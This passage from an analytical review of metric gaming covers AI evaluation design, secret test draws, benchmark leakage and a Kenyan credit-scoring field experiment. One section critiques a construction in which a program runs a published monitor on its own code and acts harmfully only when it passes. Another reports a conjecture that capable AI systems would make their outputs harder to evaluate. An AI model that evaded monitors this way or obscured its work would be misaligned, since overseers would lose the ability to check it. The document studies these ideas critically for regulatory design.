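Wang and Huang also claim that distortion must eventually grow as coverage falls, but Proposition 1, which they cite, doesn't establish this. Their own model contains counterexamples. If *λ* is 0.5 and the developer has one measured area and one unmeasured area, the loss of total safety is 5%. If there are instead 100 equally important unmeasured areas and the reward for the measured area stays the same, the loss is only 0.5%. A metric that covers almost nothing diverts little effort, though an observer also learns little from it.

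Wang and Huang present the paper's most alarming claims as conjectures. The first is that a sufficiently capable AI system would start putting effort into making its outputs harder to evaluate, instead of just neglecting whatever the evaluation misses. The second is that, beyond that point, a more capable system might serve its designers worse. Both conjectures assume that the coverage of evaluation stays the same or shrinks as systems become more capable, and the proof of the first is incomplete.

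Companies can also make themselves hard to evaluate, as with the thousands of trivial fault reports described in the first section. But the history of other industries gives regulators reason to expect this, whether or not the conjectures about AI systems are true.

### A program that outwits its monitor

Alpay and Alakkad (2025), in *Fixed-Point Theorems and the Ethics of Radical Transparency*, claim more broadly that for any published monitor, some program can pass it while violating its purpose. A monitor here is a procedure that reads a program's code and always returns a pass or a fail. The argument relies on Stephen Kleene's 1938 recursion theorem, which implies that a program can obtain its own complete code and use it in a calculation.

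Their program works in three steps.

1. It obtains its own code.
2. It runs the published monitor on that code.
3. If the result is a pass, it does something harmful. If the result is a fail, it behaves harmlessly.

Alpay and Alakkad argue that the monitor must pass this program, which then does harm. If the monitor failed it, the program would behave harmlessly, and that verdict would contradict their assumption that harmless behaviour always passes.

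However, a monitor doesn't have to pass every harmless program. It could fail any program that contains instructions for the harmful action, including this one. The program would then behave harmlessly, so failing it would be a mistake, but not a dangerous one.

The construction proves that every monitor of this kind misjudges at least one program, either by passing a harmful one or by failing a harmless one. A regulator can avoid passing harmful programs by failing more harmless ones. In the extreme case, a monitor that fails every program never passes a harmful one, but is useless.

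The theorem excludes that case by assuming that some program violates the monitor's purpose but "might pass the audit". If "might" means "does", the assumption already contains the conclusion, and the recursion theorem adds nothing. The paper is also visibly unfinished, since the proof of another result ends with Alpay and Alakkad doubting their own claim.

A program that the monitor misjudges also exists whether or not the monitor is published. Publication makes such a program easier to write, and a regulator needs to know how much easier, but the theorem doesn't address this. It proves that one such program exists among infinitely many, without showing how common they are, how hard they are to find, or whether any would be useful as a product. The program also has to run the monitor before it acts. If the monitor needs a day on thousands of chips, a model that must answer within seconds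 can't evade it this way.

Alpay and Alakkad accept that randomness or secret criteria could defeat their construction. If the rule were public but the draw secret, a program could still calculate its odds of passing and misbehave when they were good. But it could no longer be certain of passing, so the size of the penalty would matter again. The next section covers a theorem on published fixed test sets, which are closer to what regulators use.

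### What a pass can still reveal

A metric can lose a lot of precision and still be informative. In Frankel and Kartik's model, a decision-maker that refits its rule until the weight is stable always does better than one that ignores the data. In the example with the highest stakes, the score still explains 20% of the variation in true safety.

The example of 200 developers shows how a pass loses its value. Of these developers, 80 are safe, so an observer who knows nothing else should assign each one a 40% chance of being safe. The table keeps the threshold at 70. It also keeps the cost at $1 million per point for half the developers and lowers that cost for the other half.

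| Cost per point for the cheaper half | Developers that pass | Chance that a developer that passes is safe |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 80 | 100% |
| $500,000 | 90 | 89% |
| $200,000 | 120 | 67% |
| Nothing | 140 | 57% |

Even when half the developers can game the metric with no effort, a pass raises the estimated probability that a developer is safe from 40% to 57%, and a fail shows that the developer is unsafe.

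This holds because gaming ability in the example is unrelated to safety. If instead all 120 unsafe developers could game the metric for free and the 80 safe ones paid $1 million per point, everyone would pass at 70, and passing would not distinguish safe developers from unsafe ones. If the regulator then raised the threshold to 80, the 20 safe developers with original scores between 60 and 69 would fail and all the unsafe ones would still pass. Only 33% of the developers that passed would be safe, compared with 40% of all developers, so passing would be evidence that a developer was unsafe.

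Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, warn of a similar reversal in AI training, where a measure optimised hard enough can become negatively correlated with the goal it stands for. They argue that nobody can know in advance how much optimisation will cause this. Their argument is about AI models, and a company that pays for each point it fakes may stop well before the correlation reverses. But a regulator can't detect a reversal from the scores alone. It would have to establish some developers' true safety another way, for example by thoroughly inspecting a random sample of those that passed and those that failed.

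## Simulation: two audit designs with published rules

A regulator needs to know what gaming costs each developer to set the thresholds and weights in the previous sections well. Two papers from 2026 propose audit designs that don't require this knowledge and test them against simulated opponents. Burnat and Davidson's design makes everything public, including the items, and changes how the metric scores them. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the scoring procedure public but draws the items in secret.

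### One score for every version of a post

Burnat and Davidson consider an online platform that recommends posts to children. An automated detector gives every post a risk score from 0 to 1, and the platform passes its audit if the average score of its recommendations is within a published budget, such as 0.20. Because the platform knows every score, it can choose captions that lower them. If a harmful video scores 0.95 with one caption and 0.15 with another, the platform can switch captions, pass the audit and keep showing children the video.

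To prevent this, the auditor publishes a list of which versions count as the same content. The auditor decides which changes to consider, such as new captions or paraphrases, and which features must stay fixed, such as the target of a threat. Annotators then judge how likely two versions are to mean the same thing, and the auditor links every pair above a published confidence level. All the versions connected by links form a semantic class. For example, HateCheck, a public set of 3,728 test cases for hate-speech detectors, contains four sentences expressing hatred of women that differ only in their wording ("hate", "despise", "detest" and "absolutely loathe").

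A metric is manipulation invariant if the platform can't change its score by swapping versions within a class. Scoring each version separately fails this test as soon as two versions in a class get different scores. Burnat and Davidson instead give every version the highest score in its class, which they call the semantic envelope:

Env(*v*) = the maximum of *m*(*u*) over all versions *u* in the same class as *v*,

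where *m* is the detector's score. The video now scores 0.95 with either caption.

Giving every version the class average would also remove the reason to swap, but it would lower the score of a version that the detector had correctly flagged. A rule that gives the whole class one score, and never scores a version below the detector's own figure, must use at least the highest score in the class. The envelope uses exactly that score, so it is the mildest such rule.

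### The cap on harmful recommendations

Let *H* be the share of recommendations that are harmful, *M* the audit score under the envelope, and *α* the coverage, meaning the lowest envelope score of any harmful class. Each harmful recommendation contributes at least *α* to the average, and harmless ones contribute zero or more. So

*M* ≥ *αH*, and therefore *H* ≤ *M*/*α*.

The paper's main example has three harmful classes with two versions each. The detector scores the versions 0.95 and 0.15 in the first class, 0.85 and 0.10 in the second, and 0.90 and 0.12 in the third. Coverage is the lowest of the three classes' highest scores, 0.85. With a budget of 0.20, harmful recommendations cannot exceed 0.20/0.85 = 0.235, or 23.5% of the total. If the auditor scores versions separately, the lowest score of a harmful version is 0.10. The cap is then 0.20/0.10 = 2.0, or 200%, so it does not limit harmful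 recommendations.

The 23.5% cap holds for every mix of the listed versions, no matter how much the platform gains from passing or how easy it is to swap captions. The threshold rules in earlier sections offered no such guarantee.

Burnat and Davidson then simulate a platform that maximises engagement within the budget. Under the envelope, its best choice is to mix the most engaging harmful video, which scores 0.95, with a harmless post that scores 0.14. If *p* is the share of the harmful video, the budget requires

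0.14(1 − *p*) + 0.95*p* = 0.20,

which gives *p* = 7.4%.

| How the audit scores versions | Cap on harmful share | Harmful share the platform chooses | Engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separately | 200% | 100% | 0.820 |
| Class average | 42.1% | 14.6% | 0.683 |
| Class maximum | 23.5% | 7.4% | 0.672 |

They repeated the exercise on 500 randomly generated catalogues of posts. The average harmful share was 100% with separate scores, 26.6% with class averages and 11.6% with class maximums. On a smaller catalogue, they tried all 53,130 mixes in steps of 5% and found none that exceeded the envelope's cap. Two automated solvers, Z3 and cvc5, gave the same results on all 15 logical checks of the design. In a three-round version of the audit, swapping captions raised the worst possible harmful share from 10% to 100% under separate scoring but had no effect under the envelope.

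The solvers and the exhaustive search confirm that the code matches the proof, but they couldn't have contradicted a correct theorem. The size of the improvement depends on the catalogues, in which Burnat and Davidson gave every harmful post a low-scoring twin and kept coverage at or above 0.75. When they used classes from HateCheck with invented detector scores, the harmful share fell from 47.2% to 17.2%. They haven't tried the design on a real platform.

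### False alarms and gaps in the list

Using the maximum also raises a harmless post's score whenever the detector wrongly flags one of its versions. If each harmless version has an independent 2% chance of being wrongly flagged, a harmless post with one version has a 2% chance of a high score, but one with 50 versions has a 64% chance. A platform might have to stop recommending a popular news story because the detector wrongly flagged one of its many captions. The simulations can't show how large this effect is, because the harmless posts in the generated catalogues have only one version each, and those in the HateCheck example all get the same low score.

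A single false alarm would affect the class average less, but the table shows that the average also permits about twice as much harmful content while adding hardly any engagement.

The certificate also depends on where the auditor draws the boundaries between classes. In one test, Burnat and Davidson raised the confidence required to link two versions from 0.70 to 0.90. This split a harmful class in two, with the low-scoring version on its own, and coverage fell from 0.85 to 0.10, too low for the certificate to be useful. Burnat and Davidson recommend reporting any harmful class that the detector mostly misses as uncertified. That is honest, but the platform could then fill its recommendations with content from that class.

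Annotators may also label a harmful post as harmless. To allow for this, the certificate adds an error term *η*:

*H* ≤ *M*/*α* + *η*.

*η* must cover the worst error rate for any single version, not just the average, because a platform could recommend one mislabelled post to everybody. With coverage of 0.90 and a worst error rate of 18%, the cap is 0.20/0.90 + 0.18, or about 40%.

Burnat and Davidson suggest at least three annotators per version and estimate about an hour of work for a class of 20 versions. This seems too optimistic. Even if all three annotators agree with the label, the standard 95% confidence bound on the error rate is 63%, which would raise the cap to 85%. Lowering the bound to 18% takes 16 annotators who all agree.

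The paper excludes versions that the platform invents after the auditor publishes the list, unless they come from a type of change already on the list. It also excludes bargaining over the list, except for a brief sketch where a platform asks the auditor to treat more versions as equivalent. Adding links never lowers a score under the envelope, so a platform would do better to argue for fewer links, as the test with the 0.90 confidence level shows.

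An AI regulator could treat all the wordings of a harmful request as one class and fail a model on that request if it complies with any of them. A developer would then gain nothing by training its model to refuse only the usual wording. But a safety test contains only a sample of what users may ask, unlike the platform's catalogue, which contains everything the platform can recommend. A developer could train on every published wording, and the certificate wouldn't cover any other request.

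The design may suit incident reports better. If a developer could describe the same event as a "service fault", a "policy violation" or a "security breach", the regulator could assign all three the severity of the worst one. The developer would then have no reason to choose the mildest description, although it could still leave the incident unreported.

### Tasks the evaluator doesn't know about

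Truong and colleagues study a problem that remains even if developers never memorise test items. An evaluator may know only some of the tasks that matter, while developers often know about others from their own private tests.

In their evaluation game, the evaluator first publishes a scoring rule and a method for choosing tasks. The developer then decides what kind of model to build, and the evaluator chooses the tasks and publishes the score. If *f*(*θ*) is the performance of model *θ* on task *f*, and *μ*(*f*) is how much that task matters to society, the value of the model is

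*u*(*θ*) = the sum of *μ*(*f*) × *f*(*θ*) over all tasks.

They prove that if the evaluator's knowledge is incomplete, no fixed published set of tasks can guarantee that the developer builds the best model. A developer that knows the set builds whichever model scores highest on it. A different model could always do much better on a task outside the set that is important enough to outweigh the rest, but the published score gives the developer no reason to build that model.

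This is a worst-case result, and the loss is smaller if the missing tasks need the same skills as the published ones.

A secret draw can lead the developer to spread its effort across more tasks. Suppose four tasks matter equally: resisting misuse in cyberattacks, biology, fraud and surveillance. The evaluator has tests only for the first two. Performance on each task is the square root of the share of effort the developer gives it.

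| What the developer knows | Effort on each tested task | Effort on each untested task | Expected test score | Average over all four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The evaluator will use both tests | 50% | 0% | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| The evaluator will draw one task, and any of the four seems equally likely | 25% | 25% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The evaluator will draw one of its two tests | 50% | 0% | 0.71 | 0.35 |

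In the middle row, the developer prepares for fraud and surveillance because it believes the evaluator might test them. The model is safer overall, but its test score is lower than in the first row. Anyone comparing scores before and after the change would conclude that safety had declined.

The last row shows that, in this example, hiding the draw helps only if the developer is also unsure what the evaluator can test and overestimates the evaluator's abilities. Like the price of opacity, the effect of secrecy depends on developers' mistaken beliefs. A regulator that published its whole question bank and kept only the selection secret would lose this benefit.

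Truong and colleagues bound the loss from wrong beliefs at 4*B* × TV. *B* is the largest difference between any two models on a single task, so it is also the largest possible loss. TV is the total variation distance between the developer's beliefs about the draw and the tasks' true importance, calculated as half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. If the developer in the example believed the probabilities were 30%, 30%, 20% and 20% instead of 25% each, TV would be 0.1 and the loss could not exceed 0.4*B*.

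### A secret draw from a known pool

A secret draw can still help when the developer knows the whole pool. In Lazear's comparison with speed traps, it helps because the authorities can't check everything. It can also help when the developer dislikes risk. That idea goes back at least to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that civil service candidates would study the whole syllabus if they didn't know which part an exam would cover.

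Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, model an employer who wants a worker to divide effort evenly between two tasks. Only the worker knows which task is easier for him. If the employer announces equal rewards for both, he does only the easier one. She can't simply pay more for the harder task, because she doesn't know which one it is. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of simple published contracts can get both types of worker, those who find the first task easier and those who find the second easier, to put effort into both tasks.

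Instead, the employer can promise to toss a coin after the work is done and reward only one task. A worker who neglects either task then risks earning very little. If he does some of both, the difference between his efforts is

ln(*λ*) / (*rβ*),

where *λ* is how many times as much the harder task costs him, *r* is his aversion to risk and *β* is the reward per unit of performance. If the harder task costs 20% more and *β* is 1, the formula gives these results.

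| Aversion to risk (*r*) | Share of effort on the cheaper task |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 71% |
| 2 | 61% |
| 4 | 55% |

The employer has to pay the worker more to accept the gamble. Ederer and colleagues find that a published contract is better if the employer knows which task the worker finds easier, if the worker doesn't mind risk much, or if balanced effort isn't very valuable. The coin toss works best when the worker finds the two tasks almost equally hard, when the worker is very averse to risk and the measurements are accurate, or when measurement errors affect both tasks alike.

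A regulator doesn't pay developers, so they would bear the risk themselves. A small company whose only product depends on one test has a strong reason to prepare for everything in the pool, but a large one that can retake the test may risk preparing for only part of it. Truong and colleagues don't assume that developers fear risk, but they do assume that developers are unsure what the evaluator knows, which is hard to maintain.

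### How repeated tests reveal the pool

Each time the evaluator publishes the tasks it drew, the developer learns more about which tasks it tends to use. Suppose the developer begins with correct beliefs about what matters to society and holds them as firmly as if it had already seen *F* draws, where *F* is the number of possible tasks. After the evaluator has revealed *m* tasks, they account for a share *m*/(*m* + *F*) of the evidence behind the developer's beliefs. TV can't be larger than this share, so the loss is at most

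4*B* × *m*/(*m* + *F*).

For example, with 200 possible tasks and five revealed per round, the bound grows as follows.

| Rounds | Tasks revealed | Largest possible loss, according to the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.10*B* |
| 5 | 25 | 0.44*B* |
| 10 | 50 | 0.80*B* |
| 13 | 65 | 0.98*B* |
| 14 | 70 | 1.04*B* |

No loss can exceed *B* anyway, so the bound is useful for only 13 rounds. In general, it becomes useless once the evaluator has revealed a third of *F*.

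Truong and colleagues could have proved a tighter bound on the loss, which is the difference between two models' performance, weighted by the error in the developer's beliefs. On any task, this difference lies between −*B* and *B*, so the loss is at most 2*B* × TV. This tighter bound is useful for 39 rounds.

On the other hand, developers may learn much faster than the proof assumes. The paper's statement of the theorem gives the developer's initial beliefs the weight of a single observation, but the proof gives them the weight of *F*. With a weight of one, even the stronger bound would be useless after the first revealed task.

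Keeping the tasks secret after each test slows the leak, but published scores also reveal information about the tasks. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) cites work by Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt showing that a developer who submits repeatedly can fit a model to a hidden test without seeing it. The paper adds that by 2024, the organisers of the ARC Prize, a competition for AI systems, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks.

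Items that are fully public can lose their value much faster. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a language model, could reproduce 96.3% of the tasks in HumanEval, a public coding test, along with their reference solutions. When researchers gave it one problem, it answered and then wrote out the next ones in order. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced only 9.1%, so the same score could mean very different things for the two models.

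The evaluator could slow the leak by drawing fewer tasks, but this makes scores less reliable. Suppose a developer averages 75 across 200 tasks, with a standard deviation of 20, and the pass mark is 70. If the evaluator draws five tasks, the developer will fail about 29% of the time by chance. With 25 tasks, it will fail only about 9% of the time, but the 4*B* bound becomes useless after two rounds.

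### Renewing the tasks

Truong and colleagues propose changing what the evaluator tests as it learns about gaps from user complaints, incidents and audits. Replacing old questions with new ones of the same kind prevents memorisation, but a developer can still learn which kinds of task come up and specialise in those.

If the evaluator shifts a share *ρ* of its testing to newly discovered gaps each round, old observations become less useful to the developer. With *k* tasks revealed per round, the effective number the developer knows about levels off at

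*k*/*ρ*.

With five tasks per round and 10% renewal, this is 50 tasks, so the 4*B* bound never exceeds 0.80*B* in the example with 200 possible tasks. The bound stays useful indefinitely only if *ρ* is above 7.5%.

That could be hard to sustain. Truong and colleagues note that HELM, a public collection of tests for language models, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers created hundreds every year. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that replacing test items becomes more expensive as AI improves, because writing them takes scarce expert judgement. The paper also favours publishing the procedure while keeping live items secret.

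### The MMLU-Pro experiment

To test their theory, Truong and colleagues used the results of 48 AI systems on 13,542 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. They estimated that eight underlying skills explained the results and built a pool of 400 tasks from the questions. The simulated evaluator knew only four of the skills, which left it with 90 tasks. The developer had a fixed capacity to divide among all eight skills.

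When the evaluator published its tasks, the developer neglected the other four skills, no matter how many tasks were published. Under a secret draw, a developer that knew about all eight skills and had sampled enough tasks came close to the best possible model. With only one of these, most of the gap remained.

They then ran the game for 200 rounds. The loss rose at first and then fell when the evaluator renewed tasks, but without renewal it kept growing, and it grew faster when the evaluator revealed more tasks. Depending on how many tasks the evaluator revealed and how quickly it renewed them, the total loss ranged from less than 0.1 to about 8. A total of 8 is 0.04 per round, on a scale where the best model is worth roughly 0.5, so the leak did much less damage than the bound allows. The worst results came from revealing many tasks and rarely renewing them, which many benchmarks do by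 default, according to Truong and colleagues.

They also give a formula for the best number of tasks to draw per round. The formula gave about 10 tasks at 1% renewal and 12 at 10% renewal, but the best numbers in the simulation were 3 and 34. At 10% renewal, a wide range of numbers did almost as well as the best one, so the formula's error there made little difference.

The mix of skills was realistic because it came from MMLU-Pro, but the developer's behaviour was simulated. The simulation also gave the developer a fixed capacity, an assumption that fits a company less well than a single model (see the previous section).

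### A simulation in which secrecy barely changes effort

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market in which six AI companies compete for 51 groups of customers over 40 rounds, with 13 benchmarks in use by the end. Language models make the companies' decisions in some runs, and fixed rules determine them in others. For each benchmark, the researchers measure the gap between a company's score and how well its model serves the customers whose needs the benchmark best matches.

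In the runs with language models, making every benchmark private narrowed this gap on ten benchmarks and widened it on three. The private versions weighted skills somewhat differently from the public ones. For example, the private version of a clinical benchmark gave less weight to medical knowledge and more to reasoning. The companies were already strong at reasoning, so scores rose even though the models were no more useful to doctors.

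When the private versions used the same weights as the public ones, secrecy had no consistent effect. In the fixed-rule runs, 93% to 96% of the change in the gap came from the new weights, and companies developing different skills had no detectable effect on 11 of the 13 benchmarks. Secrecy did not noticeably broaden the companies' efforts, the effect Truong and colleagues would have hoped for.

The two simulations don't directly contradict each other. Dave and colleagues did not tell the companies to work out what the private tests rewarded. They also withheld the exact weights of even the "public" benchmarks, so their simulation never compares private tests with a fully public metric. But it does show that a private test can be less informative than a public one if its designers inadvertently change what it measures.

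### Choosing between the designs

Burnat and Davidson's design works better when the regulator can list everything it cares about and people can agree on which items are equivalent. Anyone can then recompute the score, and repeating the audit doesn't weaken the certificate. The design of Truong and colleagues works better when the list is bound to be incomplete, as with a list of ways people might misuse an AI model. Developers and the public give up advance knowledge of the items in return for broader effort. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that this can make an evaluator harder to hold accountable.

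Outsiders could use the sealed random numbers described in the first section to check that a draw was fair, but a full check would also require seeing the drawn tasks and the pool they came from. Revealing the tasks uses up part of the leakage limit every round, and revealing the pool removes the uncertainty that made developers prepare for tasks outside it. An independent auditor could inspect both confidentially, but the public would then have to trust the auditor.

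A regulator could also combine the designs by drawing harmful requests in secret and scoring the model on each request by its worst response to any wording. Neither paper tests this combination. It would stop a developer from passing by blocking only familiar wordings, and would make it harder to train on the requests themselves. The regulator would still have to keep finding new requests and pay annotators to check that every wording of a request means the same thing.

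## Field experiment: publishing a scoring formula in Kenya

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) tested how real people respond to a public rule. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, they showed scoring formulas to smartphone owners in Nairobi and paid them according to their scores. The researchers know of no earlier study that designed rules to account for gaming, put them into use and measured how well they worked.

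The experiment imitates digital credit, in which lenders decide whom to lend to by analysing how applicants use their phones. About 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan at the time, and some borrowers had learned to game the lenders' formulas. Björkegren and colleagues cite a news report about a swindler who used 30 SIM cards to study one lender's approvals for several months, then took $30,000 in one day and disappeared.

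### The app and the weekly challenges

The 1,557 participants installed an app that recorded over 1,000 features of their phone use, such as calls, texts and battery level. Each week the app offered them a challenge, and the researchers paid participants' earnings by mobile money. The online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) lists a 27-week timetable ending in January 2020.

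The first 19 weeks provided the data for building the rules. In some weeks a participant received a flat payment, so the app recorded how that person normally used the phone. In other weeks the app offered a randomly chosen rate for one behaviour, such as 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call.

In the last eight weeks, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings ($10) if the app predicted that they were, for example, high earners. Other challenges rewarded them if it predicted that they were intelligent, married or good with technology. Each prediction used a formula based on at most three behaviours, and the payment rose smoothly with the score, with no pass mark.

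The researchers randomly varied the scoring rule and, separately, how much participants knew about it. Some participants faced an ordinary rule fitted with LASSO, a standard method that keeps only the most useful predictors, while others faced a rule adjusted for gaming. Some knew only what the app was meant to predict and how much they could earn. Others also saw the formula in plain words and a calculator for trying out different numbers of calls and texts. Nobody who had seen a formula for one target later got a challenge for the same target with the formula hidden.

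The researchers had recorded each participant's income and other traits beforehand, and participants could not change those traits by sending more texts that week. Every response to the formula was therefore gaming rather than improvement.

### Measuring what gaming costs

Suppose a rule pays *β* cents for each unit of a behaviour, a person's normal level is *x*, and moving to a different level *x*′ costs that person ½*c*(*x*′ − *x*)². The first few extra texts are easy and later ones are more of a nuisance. The person keeps going until one more unit costs as much as it earns, which happens when *c*(*x*′ − *x*) = *β*. So

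*x*′ = *x* + *β*/*c*.

The researchers could estimate *c* from the single-behaviour challenges because they chose *β* at random and saw how far behaviour moved. Their estimates were 0.035 for sending a text and 0.48 for making a call. By the formula, paying 1 cent each produces about 29 extra texts a week, but only about two extra calls.

In the raw data, the number of texts sent was 49 times as responsive to payment as the number of people called during working hours. That ratio is very rough because the estimate for texts, 24.5 per cent of payment, had a standard error of 16. Taken together, though, the behaviours clearly responded to payment.

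Incoming messages and calls were harder to change than outgoing ones, and complicated measures, such as how much a person's texting varied from day to day, were harder to change than simple counts. Paying participants for missed incoming calls increased the number of texts they sent. Björkegren and colleagues suspect that participants were texting their friends to ask them to ring.

The experiment estimated *c* much more reliably for indicators that were easy to game than for those that were hard to game. For texts, the preliminary and final estimates were the same. For the share of time a person spent within 500 metres of the research centre, the estimate went from 3.4 million to 184 billion. Both figures imply that small payments hardly affected where people went, but neither is a usable estimate. A regulator could learn from a similar experiment which indicators are easy to fake, but not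 what it would take to fake the others.

### Fitting a rule to behaviour after publication

An ordinary rule chooses a constant *α* and a weight *β* that best fit people's normal behaviour. The adjusted rule chooses them to fit the behaviour expected once people know the formula. With one behaviour, it minimises the average of

[*y* − *α* − *β*(*x* + *β*/*cᵢ*)]²,

where *y* is what the researchers would pay the person if they knew the truth, and *cᵢ* is that person's own gaming cost. The weight appears twice because it both scores the behaviour and changes it. With several behaviours, *β* becomes a list of weights and *c* a matrix, which can allow for payment for one behaviour affecting another. Most of those cross-effects were too imprecise to use, so the researchers set them to zero.

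Under a published rule, gaming adds *β*²/*cᵢ* to a person's score. Lowering *α* can cancel a gain that everyone shares, but differences in how much people gain remain and make the scores less informative, as in Frankel and Kartik's model. The table compares a typical person with a skilled gamer, whose gaming cost *cᵢ* is half as high.

| Rule | Gaming adds to a typical person's payment | Gaming adds to a skilled gamer's payment | Difference |
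|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cent per text | 28.6 cents | 57.1 cents | 28.6 cents |
| 0.5 cents per text | 7.1 cents | 14.3 cents | 7.1 cents |
| 1 cent per call | 2.1 cents | 4.2 cents | 2.1 cents |

The difference is unrelated to income. Halving the weight on texts reduces the difference by three quarters, so the adjusted rule cuts that weight heavily and barely changes the weight on calls.

In Nairobi, participants at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found gaming about twice as easy as those at the 10th. Skill with technology explained little of this difference, since people who reported advanced skills found gaming only 9% easier on average. Without the unexplained differences, the researchers' model ranked the disclosed rules by accuracy no better than a model that assumed nobody would game them.

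The two formulas for guessing income show the adjustment.

| | Ordinary rule | Adjusted rule |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | $3.01 | $3.05 |
| Each call made | +0.63 cents | +0.54 cents |
| Each text sent | −0.40 cents | −0.11 cents |
| Each text received | +0.07 cents | – |
| Each evening text, sent or received | – | −0.12 cents |

The weight on calls fell by 13% and the weight on texts sent fell by 73%, although texts sent in the evening also count in the last row. In the researchers' simulations, dropping every easily faked behaviour discarded useful information and performed worse, though it would have been simpler.

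### The measured cost of disclosure

Björkegren and colleagues measured a formula's accuracy by its root mean squared error, which is the typical gap between what the formula paid people and what it should have paid them given their true traits. The figures are averages across all the targets.

| | Formula hidden | Formula disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rule | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Adjusted rule | $3.71 | $4.13 |

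Disclosing the ordinary rules raised their error by 23%. Among disclosed rules, the adjusted ones had 11% less error than the ordinary ones, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.021). For income alone, the difference was 5%, which could easily be due to chance.

They estimate that disclosure under adjusted rules causes a loss of 9.3%. This figure compares a disclosed adjusted rule with a hidden ordinary one, so it represents what a lender would lose by replacing its current secret formula with a public one designed to withstand gaming. The loss is 11% when disclosed adjusted rules are compared with the same rules kept hidden.

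These figures have changed between drafts. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) reported losses of 23% under ordinary rules and about 8% under adjusted ones. *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2023) reported 17% and 6%, and a loss of less than 8% from replacing secret rules with disclosed ones. That last figure became 9.3% in the 2025 version. The appendix to the 2026 *American Economic Review* version has the same four average errors as the table.

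Across all the rules, participants' behaviour moved in the rewarded direction 75% of the time when the formula was public and 39% of the time when it was hidden. Participants who couldn't see the formula often guessed wrong about what it rewarded. For example, when the app offered money for looking like a high earner without explaining how, participants on average made fewer calls and sent more texts, the opposite of what the ordinary rule rewarded, though these changes could have been due to chance.

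Secrecy therefore made the rules more accurate in Nairobi, whereas it greatly increased errors in the simulations by Ghalme and colleagues. Those simulations had a pass mark, so a slightly wrong guess could make a deserving person fail, while in Nairobi it only changed the payment by a few cents. A regulator that uses a pass mark can't assume that secrecy would improve accuracy as it did in Nairobi.

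### How firm the estimates are

The researchers chose their targets partly because the ordinary and adjusted rules for them differed substantially. They acknowledge that this tends to select targets whose rules are sensitive to gaming, so both the loss from disclosure and the gain from adjustment may be larger than usual.

Some participants who tested the rules had also supplied the data used to estimate how hard behaviours are to game, which might have inflated the measured accuracy. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis without anyone they had previously paid for one of the behaviours in the formula.

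| People not previously paid for the behaviours | Formula hidden | Formula disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rule | $5.12 | $4.68 |
| Adjusted rule | $4.41 | $4.11 |

In this group, disclosure appears to make both kinds of rule more accurate. This is most likely noise, because the standard error for the hidden ordinary rules is five times as large as in the full sample. But the 23% and 9.3% figures depend on the hidden-rule errors, so neither is precise. The advantage of adjusted rules over ordinary ones when both are public is more reliable, at 11% in the full sample and 12% in this group.

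The gaming model also overestimated the error of ordinary rules once they were public, predicting $7.78 when the actual figure was $4.64. For adjusted rules it predicted $4.02, close to the actual $4.13. Björkegren and colleagues conclude that the method works by avoiding formulas that are prone to gaming, not by predicting exactly how much gaming will occur. If so, rough cost estimates may be good enough for choosing a formula, even if a regulator can't use them to predict how badly the alternatives would do.

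### Refitting instead of adjusting

Many companies respond to gaming by refitting their rule whenever it stops working. In theory, this doesn't always lead to a stable rule, and Björkegren and colleagues simulated a case in which it never does. In their simulation, behaviour A is the best predictor but is easier to fake than B or C, and half the population can game the rule ten times as easily as the other half.

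| Round | Weight on A | Weight on B | Weight on C | Error on the data used for fitting | Error after people respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.01 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 4,198 |
| 2 | −0.02 | 2.84 | −2.34 | 1.90 | 1,491 |
| 3 | 3.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 4,215 |
| 4 | −0.02 | 2.84 | −2.34 | 1.89 | 1,488 |
| 1,001 | 3.54 | −0.52 | 0.70 | 0.32 | 8,401 |
| 1,002 | 0.30 | 2.60 | −2.16 | 1.57 | 1,101 |
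| Adjusted rule | 0.29 | 0.50 | −0.01 | 7.27 | 6.86 |

The first rule rewards A, so people fake A, and A looks useless in the new data. The second rule drops A and relies on B and C. People then fake B and C instead of A, so A looks like an excellent predictor again. If the regulator refitted once a year, it would still be switching between the two kinds of rule after a thousand years.

Every refitted rule also looks good when the regulator checks it against the data it came from. In the simulation, ignoring behaviour and treating everyone alike would give an error of about 10. The refitted rules' errors are over a hundred times larger, while the adjusted rule's error is about 30% smaller. Refitting on all past data instead of the latest round reduces the swings, but the rule takes several rounds to settle and still performs worse than the adjusted one.

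The researchers picked these numbers to show how much damage gaming can do. When they simulated refitting with the gaming costs from Nairobi, gaming did less damage. The refitted rules for income and intelligence were almost as good as the adjusted ones after about four rounds, then got worse. The decline was small for income, but the rule for intelligence ended up less accurate than it had been before any refitting. To stop refitting at the right time, a regulator would have to measure each rule's accuracy after publishing it.

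### How far the results apply to AI developers

Phone use predicted the app's target traits poorly, explaining only about 3% of the variation in income and in intelligence (an R² of 0.03) even before anyone had a reason to game the formula. A rule this weak has only about 1.3% less error than paying everyone the same amount, so even a small increase in error would make it worthless. Stronger metrics can withstand a larger increase before becoming worthless. The table applies the measured increases in error to three hypothetical metrics.

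| Variation explained while hidden | If disclosure raises error by 9.3% | If disclosure raises error by 23% |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | None | None |
| 50% | 40% | 24% |
| 80% | 76% | 70% |

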